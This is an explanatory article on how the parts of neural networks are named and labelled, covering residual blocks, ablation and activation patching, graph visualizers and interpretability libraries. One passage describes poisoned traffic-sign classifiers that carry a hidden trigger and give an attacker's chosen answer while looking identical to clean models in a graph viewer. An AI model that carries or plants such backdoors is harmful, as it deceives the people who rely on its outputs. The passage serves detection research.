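# Human-readable labels for the parts of neural networks

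## Parts of a neural network and what a label on one claims

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The steps depend on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure starts the weights at random values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the ones the trainers want. Engineers design how the parts of a network connect, but because training sets the weights, they usually don't know what a given part does.

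Some labels for the parts of a neural network, such as "residual block", come from the network's design. Others, such as "dog detector", record a researcher's finding or guess about what a part learned in training. Most labels of this second kind come from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers want these labels to help them find and change the part that causes a mistake, and a wrong label leads them to the wrong part.

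### The parts

The basic part of a neural network is the layer. It takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually puts each sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results, called activations, are the next layer's input. In a fully connected layer, every output number depends on every input number, and each output is called a neuron. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture and record how strongly each place matches it. Each such set of weights produces a map of match strengths, called a channel. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a much-studied image network, has 2,048 channels. "Unit" can mean either a neuron or a channel, and people often use "channel" for both as well.

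Very deep networks group their layers into residual blocks. Kaiming He and colleagues, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), defined the block by an equation:

y = x + F(x)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the block, y is the list leaving it, and F is the function the layers inside compute. In the two-layer example, F(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), so the layers multiply x by one table of weights (W₁), apply ReLU (σ), and multiply the result by another table (W₂). The block then adds F(x) to x, entry by entry, to give y. "Residual" refers to F, which only has to supply the difference between x and the block's desired output.

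The skip connection, called a "shortcut connection" in the 2015 paper, is the path that carries x around the layers to the addition. In its plain form it has no weights and doesn't change x, so a block whose F outputs zeros outputs x unchanged. The two lists are added entry by entry, so they must have the same length. Where a block changes the length, designers can add a weight table Wₛ to the shortcut, so that y = Wₛx + F(x). This type of skip connection does change x.

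Stack several blocks and the additions pile up. If x₀ is the input to the first block and x₁, x₂ and so on are the outputs of successive blocks, then after L blocks the network holds

x_L = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + F_L(x_{L−1})

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, consists mostly of such blocks. It keeps a running sum for each position in the text, which researchers call the residual stream. Each part computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. F₂ acts on x₁, which already contains the output of F₁, so changing an early term also changes the later ones. This makes it a little misleading to read the formula as a list of separate contributions that one could label one at a time.

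"Head" has two unrelated meanings, and language models contain both kinds. A classifier head is the last layer or layers of a network, which turn activations into scores. An image classifier produces one score per class ("beagle", "teapot"), and a language model produces one per token (a word or a piece of one). The scores are just a list of numbers until somebody attaches the class names. *A Spacetime Approach to Generalized Cognitive Reasoning in Multi-scale Learning* (2017) makes the more general point that reducing many inputs to a few outputs is meaningful only when people can unambiguously match the output channels to named concepts.

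An attention head is part of a transformer layer and moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights that sum to 1 to the current token and every earlier one. It takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens and adds a transformed version of that average to the residual stream. If a head puts a weight of 0.95 on the previous token, nearly everything it adds comes from that token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, has one classifier head and 144 attention heads.

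### Structural, response and role labels

Of three people describing the same channel in an image classifier, one might call it channel 212 of layer 30, another a dog detector, and the third the channel that raises the "beagle" score. All three could be right, but they are making different claims, and different evidence would refute each one.

| Kind of label | On this channel | The claim | What would refute it |
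|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | "layer 30, channel 212" | The part is of this type and sits in this place | The code has something else there |
| Response | "dog detector" | Dogs make the channel active and other things mostly don't | Dog pictures that leave it inactive, or many dogless pictures that activate it strongly |
| Role | "raises the beagle score" | The channel's output contributes to this result | The score stays put when the output is gone |

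A structural label, such as "layer 30, channel 212", is close to certain because anyone with the code can check it. It contains no information about training, since it was already correct when the weights were random.

A response label summarises a set of observations, so its accuracy depends on the pictures the researcher tried. If nearly every dog in the collection wears a collar, the channel may be responding to collars, which the researcher can check by showing it dogs without collars and collars on their own. Software now writes response labels in bulk, and its developers often evaluate the labels by asking people to vote. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), crowd workers compared the descriptions that four automatic methods gave to neurons in ResNet-50. They picked the paper's own method as best about 51% of the time, against 23% for the runner-up.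 This is decent evidence that its descriptions fit the neurons' responses better than the competing ones did, but a description can win such a vote and still be wrong. The result is also no evidence of what the network does with a neuron's output, because nobody switches the neuron off during the vote.

A response label can in fact hold while the matching role label fails. Channel 212 might light up for every dog in the world while the later layers give it almost no weight, or while a dozen other channels carry the same information. The reverse can happen too. If the beagles in the training photographs mostly stood on lawns, a channel that responds to grass could raise the beagle score. "Raises the beagle score" would then be true and "dog detector" false. (All of this takes for granted that channels and heads are sensible things to label in the first place, which some researchers dispute.)

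### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can test a response label just by observing the part, but to test a role label they have to interfere with the network. There are two standard ways to do this.

Ablation means removing a part, or replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and then seeing what changes. To ablate a residual block, a researcher deletes F and leaves the skip connection in place, so the input passes straight through.

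Activation patching uses two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a beagle photograph and records the output of channel 212, then runs it on a teapot photograph and replaces the channel's output with the recorded one. If the beagle score goes up, the channel carries information that later layers use to score beagles. Unlike ablation, which tests whether the network's output depends on a part, patching tests whether the part transmits the difference between two particular inputs.

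Both tests are easy to misread, even in a network small enough to work out by hand. Consider a network of two residual blocks that handles a single number. Block 1 adds F₁(x) = x, which doubles whatever arrives. Block 2 adds F₂(x) = −x/2, which halves it. For an input of 4:

| Network | After block 1's position | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocks | 8 | 4 |
| Without block 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Without block 2 | 8 | 8 |
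| Without both | 4 | 4 |

"Residual block" is the correct label for both parts. It fits the equation, and inspecting the code would confirm it. But a reader can't tell from the label that the second block undoes the first.

Ablating one block at a time doesn't reveal it either. Deleting block 1 halves the output and deleting block 2 doubles it, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that both are important. Only the last row shows that the network can lose the pair without any change in its output. The wording of the role label also matters, because block 2 "undoes block 1" only while block 1 is present, but it "halves its input" either way.

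The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the part's output. Suppose the network only ever sees the inputs 4 and 10. Block 2 adds −4 for the first and −10 for the second, an average of −7. On input 4, replacing the block's output with zero raises the result from 4 to 8, while replacing it with the average lowers the result from 4 to 8 − 7 = 1. Zero removes the block's contribution entirely, whereas the average keeps a typical contribution and removes only its fit to this input. A report that a part "matters under ablation" is therefore incomplete without the replacement value.

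In the same network, block 1 adds 10 on input 10. Patching that 10 into the run on input 4 brings the sum after block 1 to 14, which block 2 halves to 7. The output moves exactly halfway from 4 to 10 because block 1 carries half of the difference between the inputs and the skip connection carries the other half. Patching block 2 instead inserts its −10 into the run on 4, and the output is 8 − 10 = −2, further from 10 than before. One would expect this of a part that subtracts, so the result hints at block 2's function, which its structural label could not do.

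### Wishful mnemonics

People worried that names could imply more than the evidence supports long before today's networks. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) attacked his colleagues' habit of giving programs and data structures names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". In programming, a mnemonic is a name chosen to remind the reader what a piece of code is for.

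McDermott granted that naming code by its purpose is normally good practice. A programmer who calls a routine SORT knows how to sort, and anyone can check whether the list comes out in order. But nobody has ever implemented understanding, and a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND picks the name in the hope of getting closer to the first implementation. Until there is proof, McDermott wrote, such a researcher is "merely begging the question", and is the person most likely to be fooled by the name. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, summarising the paper for programmers 33 years later, wrote that the identifier describes what you would like the program to do instead of what it does.

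McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034, a name with no content, and then seeing whether researchers could convince themselves or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding. He also allowed names that describe the mechanism. If a researcher's theory is that understanding consists of finding intersections in a network of nodes, the program could be called NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. People can then check that it finds intersections, and argue separately about whether finding them amounts to understanding. He also criticized Conniver, a programming language he had helped create, for calling its multiple databases "contexts", which he thought made understanding a sentence in context sound easy.

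The label "layer 30, channel 212" only identifies a part of a modern network, like McDermott's G0034. "Halves its input" describes what the part computes, like NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. "Dog detector" is closer to UNDERSTAND until somebody has tested whether the part does detect dogs. The comparison is imperfect because McDermott's programmers named things before building them, while interpretability researchers name things that training has already produced, usually after making some observations. These researchers are less at risk of wishful thinking than of generalizing too far from a few observations. Structural labels can also mislead. "Attention" is a word from psychology, but the part it names computes a weighted average.

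Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the criticism to the vocabulary of the whole field. She argued that "neural" networks resemble brains only loosely, and that "learning" suggests an ability to use what one has learned in new settings, which the networks of the time often lacked. She also criticized the names of tests. When machines beat the human score on a benchmark called the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", headlines announced that machines had surpassed people at understanding language, though the benchmark covered only a narrow version of that skill. Her complaint about the name doesn't depend on how good language models have become since, because it is about what the benchmark measures.

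Mitchell also responded to the objection that such language is just shorthand and experts know better. She argued that shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. The claim about the public is plausible. For the claim about experts, she offered quotations, such as a DeepMind researcher describing when the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win". These show that experts talk this way, but not that doing so changed their beliefs.

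Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) applies McDermott's phrase to "reasoning" models, language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The essay describes a 2025 experiment on open models that applied ablation to pieces of text instead of pieces of network. It found that 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The models do solve hard problems, and the essay mentions one model that settled a famous open question in mathematics in May 2026. But the experiment casts doubt on the role label "reasoning", which implies that the text produces the answer.

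Researchers still need names for the parts, because they can't search for a part that has no name or argue about it with a colleague. Quanta Magazine wrote, "We have to call it something while we figure out what it is," and compared such names to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that an engine contains horses. *A Spacetime Approach to Generalized Cognitive Reasoning in Multi-scale Learning* adds that names are most useful when people share them, because shared names let people communicate a concept and store it in a common memory.

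G0034 does badly on this count because it identifies only one loop in one program. If two laboratories find parts that do the same job in different networks, and one writes "layer 9, head 6" while the other writes "layer 22, head 11", searching for one name won't find the other. A name based on function carries over from one network to the next, along with any mistake in it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends terms that describe a system's proven capabilities and don't invite guesses about its nature. For a part of a network, that would mean a name no broader than the tests behind it, such as "raises the beagle score on these photographs", until somebody has tested it on others.

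## Naming blocks in a computation graph: the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer

Anyone with a network's code can check its structural labels, but a computer doesn't run the code as the designer wrote it. TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks, first turns the code into a computation graph. Each node is an elementary operation, such as a convolution, an addition or a ReLU, and each edge is an array of numbers passed from one operation to the next. "Residual block" is the designer's name for a group of these nodes, and no single node has that name.

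The groups are hard to spot because the graphs are huge. The library's white paper, *TensorFlow* (2016), reports that the graph for training a network similar to Inception, Google's 2014 image classifier, has over 36,000 nodes. Standard drawing software turns a graph like that into a tangle. The TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, part of a dashboard called TensorBoard, is meant to produce something closer to the diagram a designer would sketch by hand. *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works.

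### From operations to boxes

The visualizer groups operations by their names in the source code. Programmers could already give operations names that look like file paths, which helped with debugging. In an example from an early user guide, *TensorBoard*, a programmer opens a "name scope" called *hidden* and creates three operations inside it, whose full names become hidden/alpha, hidden/weights and hidden/biases. The visualizer draws one box labelled "hidden", and double-clicking it shows the three operations.

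Next, the tool clears away nodes that add little to a reader's understanding of the design. Setting up one table of weights can take three lines of code, which set its starting values, create the table and log its history. Each line creates a node, and the second also creates nodes for assigning and reading the table. The visualizer takes the constants and the logging nodes out of the layout. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues explained in a talk that this is safe because each of these nodes connects to only one other operation, so no path between two other nodes runs through it. The tool also sets aside nodes with very many connections, such as those that save the model or compute the adjustments to its weights. The number of connections is a rough guide to a node's importance, but it usually works, and users can move a node back when it doesn't.

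The visualizer then merges all the edges between two boxes into one. This lets it lay out each box separately and keeps the picture stable when somebody opens one. However, merging loses some detail. For example, if a residual block's convolutions and addition are in the same box, the skip connection enters the box along the same merged line as everything else, so the closed box looks just like a block with no skip connection.

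Finally, the tool gives boxes with the same internal structure the same colour and leaves boxes with a unique structure grey. It collapses a run of boxes into a stack if their structures match and their names differ only by a number at the end. Thorhallsson, who presented the paper to a class at the University of British Columbia, noted that finding identical subgraphs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

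### What users said

The feedback came from a questionnaire for Google employees, mailing-list conversations and comments in online articles. Users liked the tool. One said it was "good to verify that we got what we intended" after several layers of functions and configuration files. Another used it to look up the name of an array they wanted to study further. People also put screenshots of the tool in tutorials and in questions on programming forums.

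All this is decent evidence that developers found the pictures useful, but testing whether they read them correctly would require questions with right and wrong answers.

Wongsuphasawat and colleagues reported that many users kept changing the names in their code until the picture matched their mental model, especially before showing it to others. This is sensible, since it makes the picture clearer. But renaming a scope doesn't change the computation, so if the mental model is wrong, the picture will show the same mistake.

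### Finding repeats without good names

Many graphs come with poor names, or with none that a reader recognises. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Visual Simplification of Computational Graphs in Deep Neural Networks*, built a viewer that finds repeats by giving each candidate group of nodes a number, called a hash:

h(group) = [sum of h(node) + sum of h(edge)] mod 10,000,019

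"Mod" means the remainder after division. A node's own number depends on its operation type, its neighbours' types, how many edges enter and leave it, how many constants and parameters are attached to it, and which box contains it. An edge's number depends on the operation types at its two ends. The viewer treats groups with equal hashes as copies and draws them as one pile with a count.

The sum leaves out the node's own name but includes its box. Boxes come from name scopes supplied by the programmer or the library, so the method still depends slightly on names. The viewer piles up copies that share a starting node, an ending node, or both. By these rules, it doesn't pile up a chain of identical residual blocks, because each block begins where the previous one ended. TensorBoard's stacks do cover chains, provided somebody numbered the boxes.

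The new viewer showed 60% fewer elements than TensorBoard on average. For ResNet-50, opened to the third level of boxes, the count fell from 710 nodes to 45. In a test with 24 people, half on each tool, those using the new viewer were more accurate at counting the layers of an anonymous ResNet and at checking a graph against its code. They were faster at recognising which family an anonymous network belonged to, but not significantly more accurate. The paper reports p = 0.028 for both gains in accuracy, but these values deserve little weight because each group had only twelve people and the values come from a paired test, even though different people used the two tools.

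In *GitGraph*, Bennani-Smires and Hossmann (2018) searched for recurring subgraphs across networks instead of within one. They collected 6,863 TensorFlow graphs from public code repositories, of which 2,033 were distinct, and removed the nodes for training, saving and logging. They then looked for subgraphs that appear in at least a given share of the graphs for one kind of task, comparing nodes only by operation type. If a pattern occurred only inside a larger frequent pattern, they kept just the larger one.

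At least 30% of the image networks contained the same familiar chain: a convolution, a ReLU, max-pooling (which shrinks the map by keeping the largest value in each small patch), a reshaping step and a fully connected layer. In the text networks, the software found long patterns but did not name them. The researchers recognised them by eye as LSTM cells, a standard part of older language models.

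Frequency can also mislead, because a common pattern isn't necessarily a basic building block of a field. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the search returned a single pattern of 30 nodes that appeared once in each of 59 graphs. Bennani-Smires and Hossmann attribute the similarity to many people copying the same repository.

### A rule for residual blocks

Neither search would label a pattern "residual block". For that, one can go back to the equation y = x + F(x) and turn it into a rule. Look for an addition whose two inputs trace back to one earlier node, one along a path with weights and the other along a path without any. Here is a fragment of an image network, slightly simplified:

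| Node | Operation | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | ReLU | earlier layers |
| n2 | Convolution | n1, weights |
| n3 | ReLU | n2 |
| n4 | Convolution | n3, weights |
| n5 | Addition | n4, n1 |

The only addition is n5. Its first input traces back through n4, n3 and n2 to n1, along a path that includes two sets of weights. Its second input is n1 itself. The paths meet at n1 and the second has no weights, so this is a residual block, with n2, n3 and n4 as F and the edge from n1 to n5 as the skip connection. A fully connected layer usually also contains an addition, for its bias (a list of trained constants), but the bias doesn't trace back to any earlier operation on the input, so the rule doesn't apply to that addition.

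The rule misses blocks whose shortcut has its own weights, as in y = Wₛx + F(x). Four of ResNet-50's 16 blocks are like this, so the rule finds 12. Allowing one weighted operation on the shortcut would match the other four, but it would also match any design that adds two parallel branches.

There is a subtler problem with where a block ends. If two blocks follow each other with nothing between their additions, then

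x₂ = x₀ + [F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁)]

Since x₁ depends only on x₀, the bracket is a function of x₀, so the two residual blocks together also have the form x + F(x) and make one bigger residual block. To recover the designer's blocks, the rule has to stop at the latest node that both paths share. This is a convention, and other cuts would also be consistent with the arithmetic.

### Whose names are they?

Programmers choose how to group operations into name scopes, and their grouping can make the diagram show a loop that the graph doesn't contain. Suppose operations A and B share one scope and C and D share another. If A feeds C and D feeds B, the closed boxes show data running from the first box to the second and back. Pan and colleagues found false loops like this in MindSpore, the library their viewer is for, and they remove them by splitting one of the boxes, which changes the programmer's grouping.

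Different programmers also give the same part different names, so researchers who run one experiment on many models often have to rename the modules first. The problem is just as visible in the diagrams that researchers draw by hand. *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) sorts what such diagrams show into purpose (the task), function (how the model operates), state (what happens to the data) and form (which components there are and how they connect). Most diagrams mix these. A typical one has a row labelled "embedding layer", an operation that turns words into lists of numbers, containing blocks labelled "BERT", the name of a particular model. A reader could think the two labels name the same thing, but the network would still have an embedding layer if another model replaced BERT.

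Marshall and colleagues conceded that the separation of form from function is "neither self-evident nor entirely natural". They hypothesized that diagrams vary because authors draw whatever matches their own mental model, but they didn't test this. The errors they describe are easier to confirm. One published diagram uses three circles to represent as many vectors as there are words in the sentence, but omits the ellipsis that would show the sequence continues.

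The visualizer's developers also mixed the categories. In their talk, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues walked through a small image classifier and captioned its fully connected layers "High-level reasoning", the kind of label McDermott criticized. When they opened one of the boxes, it contained a matrix multiplication.

In *ArcText*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for describing image networks that doesn't rely on people to choose the names. It lists each layer's position number, settings and connections in a fixed order, so the same architecture always gets the same description. However, these descriptions are awkward to say aloud.

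### Names after export

Before a network runs on a phone or a specialised chip, other software converts it, and the names may be lost. The conversion commonly includes fusion, which merges several operations into one for speed. A network in the paper by Pan and colleagues contains an operation named "FusedMatMulBiasAdd", which the designer would have thought of as a multiplication followed by an addition. If a compiler fuses a residual block's addition into the convolution before it, the rule above has no addition to start from.

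The same paper describes a developer who wanted to speed up a small network. The timing report listed the slowest operation as "backbone/Conv2/Conv2D-op211", a name that didn't appear in the code, which declared two convolutions. The graph still showed how the operations were connected, so the developer identified the right one by tracing the path between the two. The slow convolution was running at a higher numerical precision than the other, and lowering the precision cut its time from 169 to 110 microseconds.

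Several of the graph viewers in use in 2025 and 2026 are made for converted models. Google still documents TensorBoard's graph view, but its newer tool is Model Explorer. In *Model Explorer*, Li and Jin (2024) credit TensorBoard for the idea of nested boxes and extract the nesting from models written in TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX, the three main libraries. Their example is MobileBert, a language model for phones. Its graph has almost 2,000 nodes, and they say it would be "almost impossible to understand" without the nesting. Because conversion often leaves no clear record of what changed, the tool can show the graphs from before and after side by side. Chip companies have adopted it. Arm publishes extensions for it, and Tenstorrent has adapted it into *TT-Explorer*. Netron, an older viewer for saved model files, is also still in use.

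Arm's *Inspect model artifacts and runtime profiles with Google Model Explorer* warns that the "layer count" on screen is the number of boxes in the current view, not necessarily the number of layers in the neural network. *Talaria* (2024), which describes a viewer from Apple, similarly notes that each node in a compiled model's graph is a task for the hardware, and that the graph is often more complicated than the architecture in the code.

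### Same shape, different weights

Even if the names are accurate, the export keeps them and the rule finds every block, two blocks with the same label can compute different things. None of these methods uses the trained weights. TensorBoard colours boxes by structure, Pan's hash uses types and connections, and GitGraph compares types of operation.

Two networks can also look different in a viewer and still give identical outputs for every input. Bennani-Smires and Hossmann point out that two fully connected layers with no ReLU between them do nothing that a single layer couldn't, since W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). A viewer shows two layers in one network and one in the other.

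A neural network's weights can contain hidden behavior planted by an attacker. In *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns*, Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2022) studied traffic sign classifiers that shared an architecture but differed in training. Some were clean, while others were "poisoned", meaning that their training images included signs with a trigger, such as a bright green polygon, paired with the wrong label. Both kinds classify ordinary pictures correctly. When the polygon is added, the clean model is still correct, but the poisoned one gives the answer the attacker chose.

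In a graph viewer, a clean model and a poisoned one with the same architecture look identical, including the colours of the boxes. To look for differences, Bajcsy and colleagues had to run images through the models and count how many of the possible patterns of positive and non-positive outputs appeared at each node.

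## One set of names for many language models: nnterp and Penzai

To read part of a running network, a researcher has to give the software the exact name that part has in the code. For open language models, that code usually comes from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which implements many architectures but has no shared naming scheme for their parts. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, so a program that ablates one layer of GPT-2 stops with an error on LLaMA. Each time researchers rewrite the names for another model, they risk picking the wrong part.

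A "layer" in these libraries is bigger than the layers described so far. It contains an attention part, with all its heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is a short stack of fully connected layers that processes each position separately. In most models the two add their outputs to the residual stream one after the other, so one transformer layer consists of two residual blocks.

### Rebuilding, keeping or renaming

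TransformerLens, a library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, originally loaded every model's weights into its own single transformer implementation, so each part had the same name whichever model the weights came from. The residual stream entering the first layer, for example, was always `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this "a beautiful design in theory", but in practice somebody had to reimplement each new architecture, and any divergence from Hugging Face's version was "a latent source of bugs".

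Some of the differences were deliberate. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, the library by default also adjusted the weights on loading to make analysis easier. One adjustment centred the residual stream. Every part of GPT-2 that reads the stream first subtracts the average of the numbers in it, so TransformerLens could remove that average in advance without changing the model's predictions. If the original stream held 3, 5 and 10 at some point in the model, the rebuilt one held −3, −1 and 4 at the same point.

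NNsight, described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), instead wraps the original model so that a researcher can read or overwrite the input and output of any part under its original name. The paper's example sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 at the last token of the prompt "The truth is the". The model then inverts the meaning of its answer, producing, for example, "lie" instead of "truth". Because NNsight uses the original model, there is no second implementation that could differ from it. But the example code finds the neurons through LLaMA's own names, `model.layers` and then `mlp.down_proj`, so it doesn't run on GPT-2.

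Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, combines the two approaches. nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight that keeps Hugging Face's implementation and gives its parts a second set of names. The old names continue to work. The new ones are "close to the LLaMA naming convention", as Dumas, in *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, puts it, and every supported model has the same six:

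| nnterp's name | Part | Name in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| `embed_tokens` | Turns each token into a list of numbers | `transformer.wte` |
| `layers` | The list of layers | `transformer.h` |
| `self_attn` (in each layer) | All of the layer's attention heads together | `attn` |
| `mlp` (in each layer) | The layer's MLP | `mlp` |
| `ln_final` | Rescales the residual stream after the last layer | `transformer.ln_f` |
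| `lm_head` | The classifier head | `lm_head` |

The renaming is just a lookup table. For GPT-2, the entries in the paper turn `transformer` into `model`, `h` into `layers`, `attn` into `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` into `ln_final`. One more entry moves `model.layers` to the top level, where it becomes plain `layers`. LLaMA's list of layers needs only that last move. For an architecture nnterp doesn't recognise, researchers can supply a table of their own. Dumas reports that the names work for more than 50 model variants. (The paper gives the number of architecture families as 16 in one place and 21 in another.)

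A wrong table would attach the right name to the wrong part, so nnterp runs four checks when it loads a model:

1. The parts' outputs have the expected shapes.
2. The attention weights sum to 1.
3. Changing a part's output changes the model's output.
4. Skipping layers "preserve[s] causality". (nnterp skips a layer by passing the layer's input on as its output.)

These checks are useful but weak. For instance, the attention part and the MLP have outputs of the same shape, so a shape check can't detect swapped names. The second check would be more likely to catch a swap, but it only applies if the researcher has switched on access to the attention weights, which is off by default because it requires a slower version of the attention code. Dumas calls the checks "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees" and warns that they may miss misidentified parts.

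### The same name for a different thing

In July 2025, Hugging Face's library changed what some model layers return without changing the layers' names. Until then, a LLaMA layer returned a tuple, a short list of Python objects. The first item was the residual stream, and any further items held extras such as the attention weights. Dumas writes that from version 4.54 on, layers in LLaMA and Qwen (Alibaba's family of open models) returned the stream itself, as a tensor (an array of numbers with several axes).

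Code written for the old version took item 0 of the layer's output. The same indexing works on a tensor, but it returns the first slice along the first axis, which in the stream is the list of prompts. Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts of ten tokens each, with 4,096 numbers per token. Before the update, item 0 was the whole stream of 8 × 10 × 4,096 numbers, but afterwards it was only the first prompt's 10 × 4,096 numbers.

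Suppose patching this layer raises the score of the right answer by 4 on each of the eight prompts. After the update, the same code patches only the first prompt, so the average gain drops from 4 to 0.5. No error message appears, and the layer seems to matter very little.

Running one prompt at a time doesn't make the old code safe either. Researchers often next select the last entry along the second axis, which used to be the last token. With the first axis gone, the second axis has 4,096 entries, so the same code returns one number from each of the ten tokens. The researcher can average or plot these numbers, and they will look like any other activations.

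Dumas reports that the change "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments" but doesn't name them, so it is hard to judge how much published work it affected. nnterp's checks caught the change on the first day, which makes sense because code that expected a tuple would have ended up with a tensor of the wrong shape.

Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025) are dated 25 July. The change was easy to miss because the six breaking changes listed in Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* don't include the layers' new return type. The same notes do describe a clean-up of the code that handles optional outputs such as attention weights, which probably removed the tuple.

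The same kind of change can also crash a program, which is better than an unnoticed error because the user can see that something is wrong. sbhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, repaired an NVIDIA example program that swaps its own layer into LLaMA. That layer still returned a tuple after the library had begun to expect a tensor, and the program crashed because a tuple lacks tensor operations. sbhavani dates the change to version 4.57, three versions later than Dumas does.

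In nnterp, `layers_output` returns the tensor whether a model's layers output a plain tensor or a tuple, and the current nnterp reference lists a function that detects which type they return. Researchers who use NNsight directly still have to check this themselves. The instructions in an earlier NNsight guide were to take item 0 of a GPT-2 layer's output. By version 0.8.4, from November 2026, NNsight's documentation describes that output as a plain tensor, so code copied from the older guide can select the first prompt by mistake. The attention part inside the layer still returns a tuple.

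Checking a structural label against the code therefore verifies it only for that version. "The output of layer 5" was a correct name both before and after July 2025. An experiment that depends on this label should record the library's version along with it.

### Libraries in 2026

A rebuilt model would have avoided the problem, because its layers are not Hugging Face's code. TransformerLens nevertheless moved away from rebuilding models in version 3.0, released in April 2026. It now wraps the Hugging Face model through an adapter, a piece of code that maps one architecture's parts onto a standard set of names. Larson reports 48 supported architectures, up from roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. The rebuilt models still load, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* mark them as deprecated, and the next major version will drop them. The project page for nnterp, now at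 version 1.3.0, still contrasts it with TransformerLens by saying that TransformerLens reimplements transformers, which was accurate until April.

The switch again left one name with two meanings. In version 3, the preferred name for the stream entering the first layer is `blocks.0.hook_in`, but the old name, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, still works as an alias. Version 3 no longer adjusts the weights by default, so in the example above the old name now returns 3, 5 and 10 instead of −3, −1 and 4. This time the maintainers documented the change prominently and provided a setting that restores the old behavior.

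TransformerLens now compares each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model, instead of relying on shapes alone. This is a stronger test than nnterp's, because a wrapper that disturbs the computation will usually change the output. It still doesn't prove that the names are right, since a wrapper with two labels swapped could reproduce the output perfectly. Larson is also working on a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft adapters for new architectures, which will make tests of the names themselves more important.

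The newest of these libraries is interp-engine, which runs the tools on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, describes 34 standard places where a researcher can read or change a model, while nnterp has six names. The 34 places also cover models with several residual streams. Lin compared interp-engine's results for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability libraries and Hugging Face, and found that the other libraries still produced "multiple incorrect outputs".

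### Penzai: names that follow the computation

nnterp's names say which parts a layer has, but not how they connect. Penzai, a library by Daniel Johnson of Google DeepMind, puts the connections into the names as well. As Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, explains, a Penzai model is a set of nested parts, and the nesting mirrors the computation. In simplified form, a layer of Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, looks like this:

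```
TransformerBlock
    Residual(delta = normalisation, then Attention)
    Residual(delta = normalisation, then MLP)
```

In Penzai, `Residual` is both the label for a residual block and the code that performs the addition. It runs whatever is in `delta` and adds the result to its own input, which is the equation y = x + F(x) with `delta` as F. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, the addition is a line of code inside the layer rather than a named part, so a printout of the model lists `attn` and `mlp` but no additions. The graph viewers in the previous section show the addition but don't mark it as the end of a residual block.

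Penzai also names the axes of its arrays. The table of weights that produces attention queries in Gemma 7B has three axes, named "heads" (16), "embedding" (3,072) and "projection" (256). With ordinary arrays, a programmer has to remember which axis comes first, and the version 4.54 bug was a mistake of this kind. In Penzai, the programmer refers to an axis by name, so code that takes the first item without specifying an axis would be much less likely to go unnoticed.

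Because the model is a data structure, a researcher can search it for parts of a given type and edit the matches. One of Johnson's examples chains four commands. The `select` command starts a search of the whole model, and `at_instances_of` narrows the search to parts of the type `Attention`. A second `at_instances_of` narrows it to the softmax inside each of those parts, which turns raw scores into attention weights. Then `insert_after` produces a copy of the model with a new part after every softmax, leaving the original unchanged.

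The new part might save the attention weights or change them. Suppose it multiplies the weights of head 3 by zero. If the head put 0.95 on the previous token and 0.05 on the current one, it now puts zero on both. Its weighted average is zero, so it adds nothing to the residual stream, and the edit has ablated the head. As written, the search would do this to head 3 of every layer, so a researcher who wants to edit only one layer has to select that layer first.

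Treescope, the companion tool, prints the edited model so the researcher can see whether the new part is in the right place. Users can fold and unfold parts, or click a button to copy the code for accessing one. Treescope also prints models from other libraries, including PyTorch.

Johnson uses Penzai to show how differently two models can arrange the same parts. A Llama layer consists of two residual blocks, one after the other. GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia research models, runs attention and the MLP side by side. If A is the attention part and M the MLP, and we leave out the normalisation, then

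Llama: y = x + A(x) + M(x + A(x))

GPT-NeoX: y = x + A(x) + M(x)

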